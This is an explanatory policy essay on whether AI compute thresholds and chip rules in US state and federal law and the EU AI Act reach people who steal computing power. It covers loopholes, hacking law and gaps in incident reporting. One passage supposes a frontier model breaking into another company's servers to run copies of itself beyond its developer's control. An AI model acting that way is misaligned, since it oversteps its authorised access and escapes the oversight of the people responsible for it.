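# Whether AI compute thresholds and chip export controls were meant to bind people who steal computing power

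## Who a rule binds, whom it targets, and what counts as a loophole

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Some government rules set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a developer owes duties to the public, such as reporting a model to the authorities, testing it or securing it. Others try to keep powerful chips, or the use of them, away from particular states, firms and criminals. Both kinds of rule are easiest to apply to those whom officials can find, such as a company that trains a large model, a manufacturer that sells chips or a data centre that rents them out. It is less clear how they apply to someone who breaks into a data centre's systems and trains a model on someone else's chips. Whether the drafters had such a person in mind, and what follows if they did not, depends on distinctions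 that debates about AI policy tend to blur.

### Why regulators count computation

A law review article by Matteo Pistillo and colleagues, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* (2025), separates two senses of the word "compute". It can mean hardware, that is, the chips and the machinery around them. It can also mean the amount of calculation that a task consumes, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step on numbers that may have a fractional part. A chip has a speed, in operations per second (FLOP/s). A training run has a total, which the article likens to the distance that a car has travelled. Roughly,

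training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of that speed achieved × running time,

so in principle a small cluster can reach the same total as a large one if its operator has long enough.

According to the article, there is no agreed standard for which computation counts toward the total. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long stage in which a model learns from a broad body of data. They leave out test runs and fine-tuning, the shorter, later training on selected data. The European Union's AI Act counts every activity meant to improve the model before its release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The same project could therefore fall above or below a threshold depending on the method of counting.

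Regulators accept this vagueness because they can use training compute to roughly estimate what a model can do before anyone has tested it. Models trained with more compute make fewer prediction errors, following a fairly regular pattern called a scaling law, and they also tend to do more in practice, though less predictably. A developer can estimate the compute before training begins, and an inspector can verify it afterwards. Only very expensive training runs reach the thresholds, so universities and small firms are unaffected. But compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, because better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same amount of it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* estimates that these improvements have been equivalent to doubling the training budget about every nine months, so increasingly capable models can fall below a fixed threshold.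 The article recommends using a threshold to decide which models need closer scrutiny, and having a procedure for adjusting it.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the broader case for governing AI through compute. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, whereas chips are physical objects with four properties that, according to the paper, make them governable. Large clusters are detectable because they need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Chips are excludable because whoever holds the hardware can keep others from using it. Computing power is quantifiable, and a handful of companies dominate several steps of the supply chain.

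From these properties Sastry and colleagues derive three things that a government could do better with compute than without it:

- **Visibility** is the ability to track who is developing and using advanced AI. Cloud companies and developers might report large training runs, for example, or states might keep an international registry of chips.
- **Allocation** is the ability to influence which systems people build, when, and who builds them. A government can subsidise compute for some projects, withhold it from others, or try to change the overall pace.
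- **Enforcement** is the ability to make people comply with AI rules. The proposals here include physical limits on how many chips can work together, and an arrangement in which several parties must consent before a risky training run can start.

Compute thresholds mainly serve visibility and export controls mainly serve allocation, though many proposals combine both with enforcement. "Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" lists diversion, evasion and circumvention among the problems that could defeat such policies, and also warns about privacy and the concentration of power. Of the four properties of compute it identifies, excludability matters most for theft. A chip's owner can exclude others only while the logins and the network around the chip are secure.

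Compute theft here means using someone else's chips without permission, through an intrusion or stolen credentials, while the chips stay where they are. Renting differs because the owner agrees to the use and is paid for it. Smuggling means moving chips across a border in violation of export law, and the smuggler may well have bought them. Stealing model weights, the numbers that store what a trained model has learned, takes the result of someone's computation but not the computing power that produced it. One group of intruders might do several of these things, but different laws apply to each.

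### Duty-bearers and targets

A duty-bearer is the person who must do something, or refrain from something, under a rule. The target is the person whose conduct or capability the drafters wanted to affect. Under a speed limit, drivers are both, since they must slow down and the legislature wanted them to. Under a ban on selling alcohol to children, the duty-bearer is the shopkeeper and the target is the child, whose drinking the legislature wanted to prevent.

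Rules on compute divide along the same line. A developer-duty rule requires an identifiable AI developer to report, test, secure or document its models, so the duty-bearer is also the target. A denial rule is meant to keep a capability from certain states, firms or persons, usually by requiring suppliers to refuse to sell, ship or rent to them. Drafters bind the supplier because a foreign army or a criminal gang has little reason to obey an American regulator, while a chip manufacturer has offices, bank accounts and a reputation to protect.

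Whether a rule binds the same party it targets affects what one can conclude when something goes wrong. If a developer trains a model above a threshold and tells nobody, the developer has both caused the harm and broken the rule. If a denied party obtains computing power anyway, that alone does not show that the supplier broke the rule. The supplier may have done everything the rule required, so one has to examine its conduct.

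### Loopholes, gaps and violations

Tax law has the best-developed vocabulary for people who defeat the purpose of a rule. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, describes avoidance in its *Introduction to tax avoidance* as "operating within the letter, but not the spirit, of the law". Evasion, in the usual modern sense, is the crime of hiding income or lying about it. Using an avoidance scheme is not in itself an offence, as HMRC's *Use of marketed tax avoidance schemes in the UK (2018 to 2019)* explains, but HMRC considers prosecution where a scheme relies on false documents or misrepresented facts. Avoidance also differs from ordinary planning, which reduces tax in ways Parliament intended. HMRC's *Avoidance Handling Process* gives the example of a saver who puts money into a tax-free account that Parliament created for savers.

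The sociologist Doreen McBarnet, partly in joint work with Christopher Whelan on company accounts, named the lawful kind of defiance "creative compliance". *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet 2001) describes four responses to a tax bill. People may pay willingly, pay while complaining, or refuse to comply, for instance by carrying undeclared cash abroad in a suitcase. They may also comply creatively, by having lawyers repackage their affairs so that the words of the law no longer apply. In one British example, financial firms avoided national insurance, a payroll contribution, by paying part of their staff's salaries in shares, which were exempt. When the government extended the charge to any commodity traded on a recognised exchange, the firms switched to fine wine, which was not traded on one and which employees could turn into cash just as quickly.

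A loophole is a way to follow the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose, as with the bonus paid in wine. A rule has a coverage gap when it does not address conduct that harms its purpose. For example, a wine merchant may always have given his staff a few bottles at Christmas without thinking about national insurance. The treasury misses out on its contribution here too, but he is not trying to get around the rule, and its wording does not cover what he does. The two categories overlap, since people who look for loopholes often look for gaps. A violation is conduct that a rule forbids, whether or not anyone is caught, as with the suitcase of cash. If customs officers wave the suitcase through, that is a failure of enforcement. The rule already forbids the conduct, so the remedy is likely to involve more officers or better information before any new wording.

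In practice, the line between using a loophole and breaking a rule is not always clear. McBarnet points out that a claim to have complied remains only a claim until a court has ruled on it, and that aggressive schemes can become fraud. She also describes Australian barristers who owed millions of dollars in tax and went bankrupt with the tax office as their only creditor. Not paying clearly violated tax law, but bankruptcy law then sheltered them from the sanctions. Critics suspected that their families had kept the assets, in which case the barristers had also exploited a loophole in bankruptcy law. Calling something a loophole therefore requires saying which rule it is a loophole in. This matters for a compute thief, whose position under hacking law may be quite different from their position under a rule about chips or training runs.

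Common usage does not settle what counts as a loophole. *Evading international law* (2017), an article on how states behave under treaties, uses "evasion" to mean complying with the letter of a rule while violating its purpose, which a tax lawyer would call "avoidance". American politicians speak of a "cloud loophole" when foreign firms rent chips that they could not lawfully import.

### Why loopholes exist

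Leo Katz, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *A Theory of Loopholes* (2010) that most loopholes have nothing to do with rules that cover too much or too little. The usual account is that loopholes come from imperfect drafting, because a legislature's words only approximate its purpose and clever people exploit the gap. His blog essay *Why What Everybody Thinks About Loopholes Must Be Wrong* offers religious law as a counterexample. Believers find ingenious ways around divine commandments, such as hiring a non-Jew to turn on the lights on the Sabbath, without supposing that God drafted them carelessly.

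Katz sketches his own explanation in *The Real Reason for Loopholes*, drawing on the theory of voting. A majority may prefer a bill to the status quo, an amended bill to the original, and yet the status quo to the amended bill. Whoever proposes the amendment can then kill the bill without breaking any rule of procedure. Legal decisions also combine several criteria into one verdict, so Katz expects the same manoeuvre to work on them.

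Katz and Sandroni's *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind it* (2022) turns the idea into a proof. A person can manipulate the law "by contraction" if removing some of his options makes an illegal option legal, even though at least one option that was already legal remains. For example, a person under deadly attack may not kill if he can escape, but he may if his only alternative is to be killed. Someone who wants to kill therefore has a reason to arrange matters so that he cannot escape. A person can manipulate the law "by expansion" if adding an option, which he need not take, makes an illegal option legal.

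A legal system is immune to both manoeuvres only if there is a single fixed ranking of all possible options and the legal ones are always the highest-ranked of those available. Katz and Sandroni argue that no reasonable legal system works this way, and the defence of duress shows why. Suppose that a robber tells someone to help with a crime (c) or suffer severe pain (p). The law permits either choice, so c and p must rank equally. If the robber threatens only to destroy his manuscript (m), the law requires him to give up the manuscript, so m must rank above c. But the law also lets him choose freely between pain and losing the manuscript, so m and p must rank equally. Then m and c must also rank equally, which contradicts the ranking of m above c. Katz and Sandroni conclude that rules against circumvention can have only limited success.

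This is a strong result about legal systems as a whole. It seems less successful at explaining where most loopholes come from, at least in rules built on a number. A compute threshold substitutes a count of operations for the danger the legislature cares about, and everyone involved knows that the two diverge. The old theory, that loopholes come from a mismatch between a rule's words and its purpose, is enough to explain a developer who stops just below the threshold. Katz and Buell also disagree about blame. Katz thinks a lawyer who exploits a loophole deserves no more criticism than a shrewd parliamentarian. Buell, in *Good Faith and Law Evasion*, regards it as a failure of law when people reshape their conduct to escape a penalty and the new conduct offends the law's purpose as much as the old. Buell would have courts look at those people's state of mind. Yet these writers all have in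 mind someone who works with the words of a rule to stay outside its penalties. The schemes in Katz and Sandroni's model are open and involve no misrepresentation or violation of the law, and McBarnet's taxpayers can defend theirs in court.

The literature on compute thresholds uses "loophole" in the same sense. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines techniques that preserve or raise a model's capabilities while lowering the training compute that counts toward a threshold. Its main example is Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump later revoked. The order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations but left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted. To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose a developer has a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. Training a better model from scratch with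 1.1 × 10^26 operations would trigger the reporting requirement. Fine-tuning the existing model on general data with another 2 × 10^25 would bring it to the same total, but neither stage would exceed the threshold by itself.

The paper covers three other routes, each of which reduces training compute. A developer can use an existing model to help train a new one, which the paper estimates can cut compute by up to about a factor of ten. It can enlarge a trained model instead of starting again, which saves 20 to 76 per cent. It can also use less compute in training and more when the model answers questions. Using 100 to 1,000 times the efficient amount to answer questions cuts training compute by roughly a factor of 100. The paper cautions that such estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes.

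All four techniques are ordinary engineering, and a developer could describe them in a published paper without admitting to an offence. As remedies, Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute, and would adjust the totals of reused and enlarged models for the compute saved. Each proposal changes the figure that a developer has to compare with a threshold, and presupposes that the developer keeps such a figure and expects a regulator to ask for it.

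### The law against the intrusion itself

A person who steals compute in the United States is already subject to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030), which is not about AI. The Act makes several kinds of unauthorised access a crime. It applies to nearly any networked machine, including one abroad if its use affects American commerce.

Paragraph (a)(4) is the closest fit. It punishes anyone who, knowingly and with intent to defraud, accesses a protected computer without authorisation and thereby furthers the fraud and obtains something of value. If the only thing obtained is the use of the computer, that use must be worth more than $5,000 in a year. At an assumed rental price of two dollars per chip per hour, an intruder using a hundred chips would pass that figure in a little over a day. A first offence carries up to five years in prison.

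Other paragraphs may apply to the same intrusion. Obtaining any information from the machine without authorisation is punishable by up to one year in prison, or five if the intruder acted for financial gain. Trafficking in stolen passwords with intent to defraud is also an offence. An intruder who deliberately impairs a system's availability by sending a program or command faces up to ten years if the victim loses at least $5,000 in a year. Some victims can sue for damages. The Act exempts lawfully authorised work by American law enforcement and intelligence agencies.

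Congress considered stolen computing, but from 1986 to 1996 the *Computer Fraud & Abuse Act* excluded any fraud in which the intruder obtained only the use of the machine. The Senate Judiciary Committee agreed in 1986 that computer time lost to repeated or sustained trespass could be serious enough for federal prosecution, and it later described the omission as a gap in the statute. The $5,000 clause, which appears in the text of a bill in a U.S. Senate report, narrowed the exception in 1996. Congress measured the theft in dollars, so the offence under paragraph (a)(4) doesn't depend on the number of operations or on whether the intruder mines cryptocurrency or trains a language model.

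The EU's Directive 2013/40/EU on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalise intentional access without right where the intruder gets past a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. The maximum sentence must be at least two years. The directive binds governments, which must legislate, but its targets are the intruders whom national courts punish.

For each rule on compute, one can ask whom it binds, whom it targets, which act and state of mind trigger it, and whether its drafters mentioned theft. These questions are fairly easy to answer for the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which both binds and targets the intruder. Paragraph (a)(4) requires unauthorised access, knowledge and an intent to defraud, and the committee papers discussed stolen computer time years before anyone trained a large language model. Rules framed around the developer, the exporter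 or the cloud company need a closer reading.

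## Reporting thresholds in the United States

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 contained the first working example of a compute threshold, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Section 4.2(a) required the Secretary of Commerce to impose two reporting duties within 90 days (Federal Register, 2023). One applied to companies that were developing a powerful general-purpose model or had shown that they intended to. The other applied to any company, individual or organisation that acquired, built or held a large computing cluster, meaning a group of machines connected closely enough to train a model together.

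### What Executive Order 14110 required

The order called the models it was concerned with "dual-use foundation models". A foundation model learns from broad data and serves many purposes. "Dual-use" meant that the model might also do well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as designing biological weapons or finding software flaws to exploit. The order left the technical conditions to the Secretary of Commerce and set provisional ones in the meantime:

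- For models in general, the threshold was more than 10^26 operations of training compute.
- For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, it was more than 10^23 operations.
- A cluster counted if its machines stood in a single data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip at the time, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at the numerical precision usual in training, so about 100,000 of them would make a reportable cluster. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, they would pass the threshold of 10^26 operations in about 29 days, at a cost of some $140 million at the two dollars per chip-hour assumed earlier. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, and 1,000 H100s would reach it in three days for about $140,000. An intruder might go unnoticed for those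 three days, but occupying 100,000 chips for a month without the owner noticing would probably be much harder.

The biological threshold is low because some specialised models are dangerous even though they need little compute. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of MegaSyn, a program for designing drugs. When researchers reversed its goal so that it searched for poisons, it proposed tens of thousands of molecules within six hours. Pistillo and colleagues also doubt that a threshold for such models is easy to apply, because an inspector may be unable to verify how much of the training data was biological, and the compute required may become too small to be worth counting.

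A developer above the threshold had to report its current and planned training, who owned and held the model's weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or do harm. Until the government published guidance on red-teaming, the results had to include any work on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. The developer also had to describe how it protected the weights and how it protected the training process "against sophisticated threats".

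Section 4.2(a) addresses intruders who might steal a developer's model or tamper with its training. In both cases the developer is the victim and reports on its own defences. The section does not mention intruders who use the developer's chips to train a different model. The same defences might also keep them out, but only as a side effect. Other parts of section 4.2 dealt with foreign customers of American cloud companies and rested on different legal powers.

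### A survey of industry

Biden needed authority from Congress to impose reporting duties on private companies, so he relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law the government uses to make sure American industry can supply the national defence. The Act lets the President demand reports and inspect records, including for studies of the country's industrial capabilities. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that also runs export controls on civilian goods with military uses, already carried out such studies by sending questionnaires to manufacturers.

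Because of this legal basis, BIS could ask developers questions and had to keep the answers confidential. The scheme did not require anyone to get permission before training a model, and it set no safety standard that models had to meet.

On 26 January 2024 BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, such models. In September it published a Federal Register notice, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), proposing to make the survey permanent. Anyone covered would email BIS every quarter about training runs above 10^26 operations and clusters above 10^20 operations per second, including those planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, which the developer would have 30 days to answer. After reporting once, a developer with nothing further to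 declare would have to confirm this for seven more quarters. The proposal also dropped the condition that a cluster's machines be in one data centre, raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second, and left biological models to a separate survey.

According to the notice, makers of aircraft, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software were building AI into their products, so officials wanted to know how many American companies were developing powerful models or had the hardware to do so, and whether the government should stimulate more development. They wanted models that would work reliably in military use and that an enemy could not easily disable. They also wanted to prepare for the possibility that foreign adversaries or non-state actors would use such models to build weapons, and to ensure safeguards against "the theft or misuse of dual-use foundation models". The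 theft mentioned here is of models, not computing power.

The proposal would have bound "covered U.S. persons", meaning American citizens, permanent residents, entities organised under American law (with their foreign branches) and anybody located in the United States. A "company" could be any organised group of people, including a university. Yet BIS estimated that only between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and described all of them as "well-resourced technology companies". It noted that the threshold in the order was higher than the training compute of all or virtually all models then in use.

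The definition, read literally, would also have covered some people who steal computing power. The first trigger was "conducting any AI model training run" above the threshold, and the notice did not require that the person conducting it own or rent the chips. A hacker in Ohio who trained a model of that size on a stolen cluster would have had to report it to BIS by email. A foreign hacker working from abroad would not have had to report, but neither would a foreign company lawfully training a model in its own country.

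The duty to report clusters is harder to apply to an intruder. It would have covered anyone "coming into possession" of a cluster, and a person who logs in to machines in someone else's building probably does not possess them. The owner would already have reported the cluster's existence. The notice did not list an intruder's use of the cluster among the things to report, although BIS could have asked about other risks to national security.

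None of this came into force. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, while the BIS rule was still a proposal. Another order required agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

Trump's June 2026 order on frontier AI, Executive Order 14409, creates a category of "covered frontier models" but relies on companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to cooperate voluntarily. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause that disclaims any mandatory licensing. The order addresses criminals through existing law, directing the Justice Department to prioritize AI-facilitated cybercrime under several statutes, including the Computer Fraud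 and Abuse Act.

### Known laboratories and hidden developers

Dean Ball, who writes the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, described the basic intention of Biden's order in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* as making sure that four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, talked to the federal government about their development and safety plans. He considered a compute threshold adequate for that temporary purpose but too crude for lasting regulation. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more small firms. If officials raise it to spare them, they miss small models that can do what only large ones could do before. Ball pointed out that 18 months after OpenAI released GPT-4, which he put at 1.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), models with 8 billion matched it on key benchmarks.

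Ball was an outside critic of the order, so his account is not direct evidence of what the drafters wanted. But it fits the estimate of zero to 15 companies and the fact that BIS began by writing to firms it already knew by name.

The published case for thresholds also assumes that officials can find the developer. In *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, Pistillo and colleagues explain why they would use a threshold as a first filter, before testing what a model can do. Such tests are better evidence of danger than a count of operations, but they are expensive and not standardized. Evaluators can also run them reliably only once the model exists, whereas a developer can report its planned compute in advance.

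Pistillo and colleagues add that a large training run is a sign that the developer has the resources to comply. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that GPT-4 cost much more than $100 million to develop, and researchers estimate that Google's Gemini Ultra cost $70 million to $290 million. This part of the argument holds only if the developer paid for its compute. Someone who stole it could cross the threshold without the money, lawyers or safety staff that such a run normally indicates.

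Some evidence suggests that officials and advocates also hoped to learn about developers they did not know. BIS said that it needed to find out how many companies were developing such models. Its proposal covered any company above the thresholds, including those it had not surveyed, and the order applied even to companies that had only shown an intention to develop a model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites supporters of thresholds including Gillian Hadfield and colleagues, who called in 2023 for a national registry of large models.

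Not everyone trusted developers to report themselves. Pistillo and colleagues write that a threshold will be ineffective if regulators cannot tell whether a developer has reached it. They discuss proposals for cloud companies to report compute use, which would be fairly simple because these companies already count chip-hours to bill customers. Under other proposals, someone would monitor compute use below the threshold to catch developers that split up a training run or outsource part of it.

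Ball also worried about concealment. Developers were learning to train a single model across several data centres, and he thought this could help an actor less visible than OpenAI hide how much compute it was using. If a rule on customer identity applied only above a certain amount of compute at each facility, such an actor could work out from the threshold exactly how finely to divide its work to avoid the rule. The BIS threshold for models was less exposed to this problem because it applied to the whole training run. A developer who divided a run would have made it harder for officials to see, but would still have had to report it.

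These hidden developers have all obtained their chips by agreement. They are firms that nobody has heard of yet, or customers who conceal what they are doing. Proposals to find them through billing records would work less well against theft. If an intruder uses stolen credentials, the chip-hours appear on the account holder's bill, so the records would initially point to the wrong person. The account holder may notice and complain, which could expose the intrusion. Neither section 4.2(a) nor the BIS notice mentions stolen computing power.

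### State laws and the revenue test

After the federal order lapsed, the states became the main source of binding duties for frontier developers, the companies that train the largest and most capable models. California had already tried to impose such duties with Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if the compute also cost more than $100 million. It based that cost on market prices, so computing power would have counted toward the $100 million even if the developer had stolen it.

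California's second attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting fine-tuning and other later modifications towards the total. Every frontier developer must publish certain information when it releases a new model and must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Such a company must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how it secures unreleased weights, and faces penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

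New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 defined a large developer by whether it had spent $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's, partly by adopting its $500 million revenue test. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026.

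A Utah bill, HB 286, combined the same two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the state senate after the White House publicly opposed it. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back.

The revenue test suggests that the drafters had established businesses in mind. State officials can find out a company's revenue, and the test spares start-ups the cost of compliance while placing the heaviest duties on companies that can afford them. A criminal group, or a foreign military laboratory with no sales, would fall outside the upper tier no matter what it trained. So would a new AI company with billions of dollars from investors and hardly any customers, although its model might be as dangerous as any other. The drafters seem to have accepted these omissions because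 they were regulating an industry whose leading members they could name.

Stealing compute therefore makes little difference to who counts as a large developer. A small group that bought 10^26 operations lawfully would also be exempt from the upper-tier duties. But theft changes who can carry out a run of that size, which makes it less safe to assume that anyone above the compute threshold will soon be above the revenue threshold too.

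The lower tier of California's SB 53 has no revenue test and applies whether or not a developer owns or rents the chips. A thief who completed a large enough training run would therefore become a frontier developer, with a duty to report safety incidents. The civil penalty would not apply, because it covers only large developers. Officials would in any case have much better reasons to prosecute under anti-hacking laws.

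### Bills in Congress

Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law as of early December 2026. The main proposal on frontier models is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) introduced on 23 July 2026. It came from a 269-page discussion draft that they had released in June and later split so that separate committees could consider the parts.

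The FRONTIER Act applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its requirements increase with the size of the developer. The main ones are publishing information about models, planning for severe risks, reporting incidents and submitting to review by independent organisations (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Obernolte, one of the bill's sponsors, said it concentrates on "the largest developers and most advanced models" (press release, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored it, described its targets as a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

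One provision of the bill aims to identify who is active in the field by creating a public registry of large frontier developers and making them disclose their ultimate owners to the Commerce Department. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, welcomes this because "we'll finally see who is operating at frontier scale". The registry could reveal a company that had kept a low profile, or an investor behind it. But it would depend on developers registering themselves, which someone who has broken into a data centre is unlikely to do.

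A dispute over state laws has held up the bill. Section 9(b) of the July version would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the core of the state frontier laws, and Trahan's office said that the laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it was more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that the full text had not appeared.

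Besides addressing state law, the revision would expand incident reporting, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It would also add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. Her position will be stronger in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

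Two other bills would impose firmer controls on developers. The first also uses a compute-based definition (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). It would require developers to join an evaluation programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request, and would bar them from putting a model on the market unless they complied. The second, the AI Kill Switch Act, was introduced in July 2026 and would require certain developers to maintain the ability to shut down their systems (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026, *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*).

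### Stolen weights and stolen compute

The state laws and the FRONTIER Act all require developers to report certain incidents. Whether a break-in at a developer's data centre qualifies depends mainly on what happens to the model weights. In California, a "critical safety incident" includes unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury, according to the codified text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. New York's 2025 text, published by the New York State Senate, was broader, covering theft of weights and unauthorised access to them whenever the event was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A second text from the New York State Senate, apparently the later amendment, instead requires death or injury, as California does.

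The July version of the federal bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), drops that condition. As published by Trahan's office, it classifies any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident.

| Text | When unauthorised access to weights is reportable | Is unauthorised use of compute listed? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | If it results in death or bodily injury | No |
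| New York RAISE Act, 2025 text | If it is evidence of an increased risk of critical harm | No |
| New York, later text | If it results in death or bodily injury | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Always | No |

If an intruder took over some of a frontier developer's chips and trained a separate model on them without accessing the developer's own weights, none of the definitions in the table would list this as an incident. New York's 2025 text came closest, because it also mentioned a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, which a serious break-in might have demonstrated. If the intruder also gained access to the weights on the same machines, the developer would have to report it under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, but in California only after someone had been hurt.

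These laws may also not cover the company whose compute is stolen. A cloud provider that rents out chips but has never trained a frontier model is not a frontier developer, so the laws do not require it to report anything. Many places where someone could steal a large amount of compute are therefore outside the reporting system.

The reporting rules apply differently if the thief is an AI system. A frontier model might break into another company's servers to run copies of itself there. If its developer had lost control of it, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would require a report even if nobody had been harmed, whereas California here too requires one only if there is death or injury. According to Trahan's summary, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the bill's definition of catastrophic risk also covers some cyberattacks and thefts that a model carries out without meaningful human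 oversight. The drafters therefore considered theft by a model, but a person who stole computing power to make such a model would come to the government's attention under these texts only through some other event, such as access to a developer's weights or harm from the finished model.

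## The EU duties for general-purpose AI models

The European Union's AI Act sets its main compute threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the American laws. It has no revenue test, so a small group with no income can have the same duties as a large company. But the duties apply to those who supply a model to the European market, so whether they apply to someone who trained a model on stolen chips depends mainly on what that person does with the model afterwards.

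### The thresholds and what follows from them

The Act's fifth chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other developers' products. Its duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission alone enforces the chapter, and its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets the definitions. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

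Because the range of tasks a model can perform is hard to measure, the Commission uses an indicative criterion. It normally treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 operations and the model can generate text or speech, or can generate images or video from a written prompt. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about that much compute. But a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 operations, and an unusually versatile model may be general-purpose even if its training took fewer than 10^23. The Commission had proposed a lower figure in its public consultation, but raised it because the examples below 10^23 were research models from universities and non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

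The Act imposes heavier duties for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's edition of July 2026, presumes that a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The Commission can change that figure as algorithms and hardware improve. It can also designate a model trained with less compute because of its capabilities or impact.

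In its guidelines, the European Commission explains how to apply the Act's broad method of counting compute. If a developer generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. If it builds on an existing model's weights, the compute that produced those weights counts too, which blocks one of the techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos describe. Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate an existing parent model, remains partly open because the compute that went into the parent need not count. A company that distilled a large model to stay under 10^25 would have every right to use its chips, and it would be using a loophole in the strict sense, at least until the Commission designated the resulting model.

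*Article 52*, in the European Commission's edition, requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. In the guidelines, the Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before the main pre-training run begins, and to notify then if the estimate exceeds 10^25. It bases this on a recital (one of the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law), according to which developers plan large training runs carefully and allocate the compute in advance. An intruder would find compute harder to estimate, because he could lose access to the chips at any time.

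A notification must include the estimated number of operations, to two significant figures, and the estimation method. The European Commission does not list who owns the chips among the things to report, so even a truthful notification might not reveal a theft. The provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof and must carry out its duties while the Commission decides.

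The substantive duties come in two layers:

- **Every provider** must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. These duties come from Article 53. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence escape some of these duties, unless the model has systemic risk.
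- **Providers of models with systemic risk** must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity. These duties come from Article 55.

As a rule of thumb, the European Commission also treats a person who modifies someone else's model as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission says the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk. If the modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. The modifier's duties under Article 53 cover only the modification, but if the original had systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and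 comply with Article 55.

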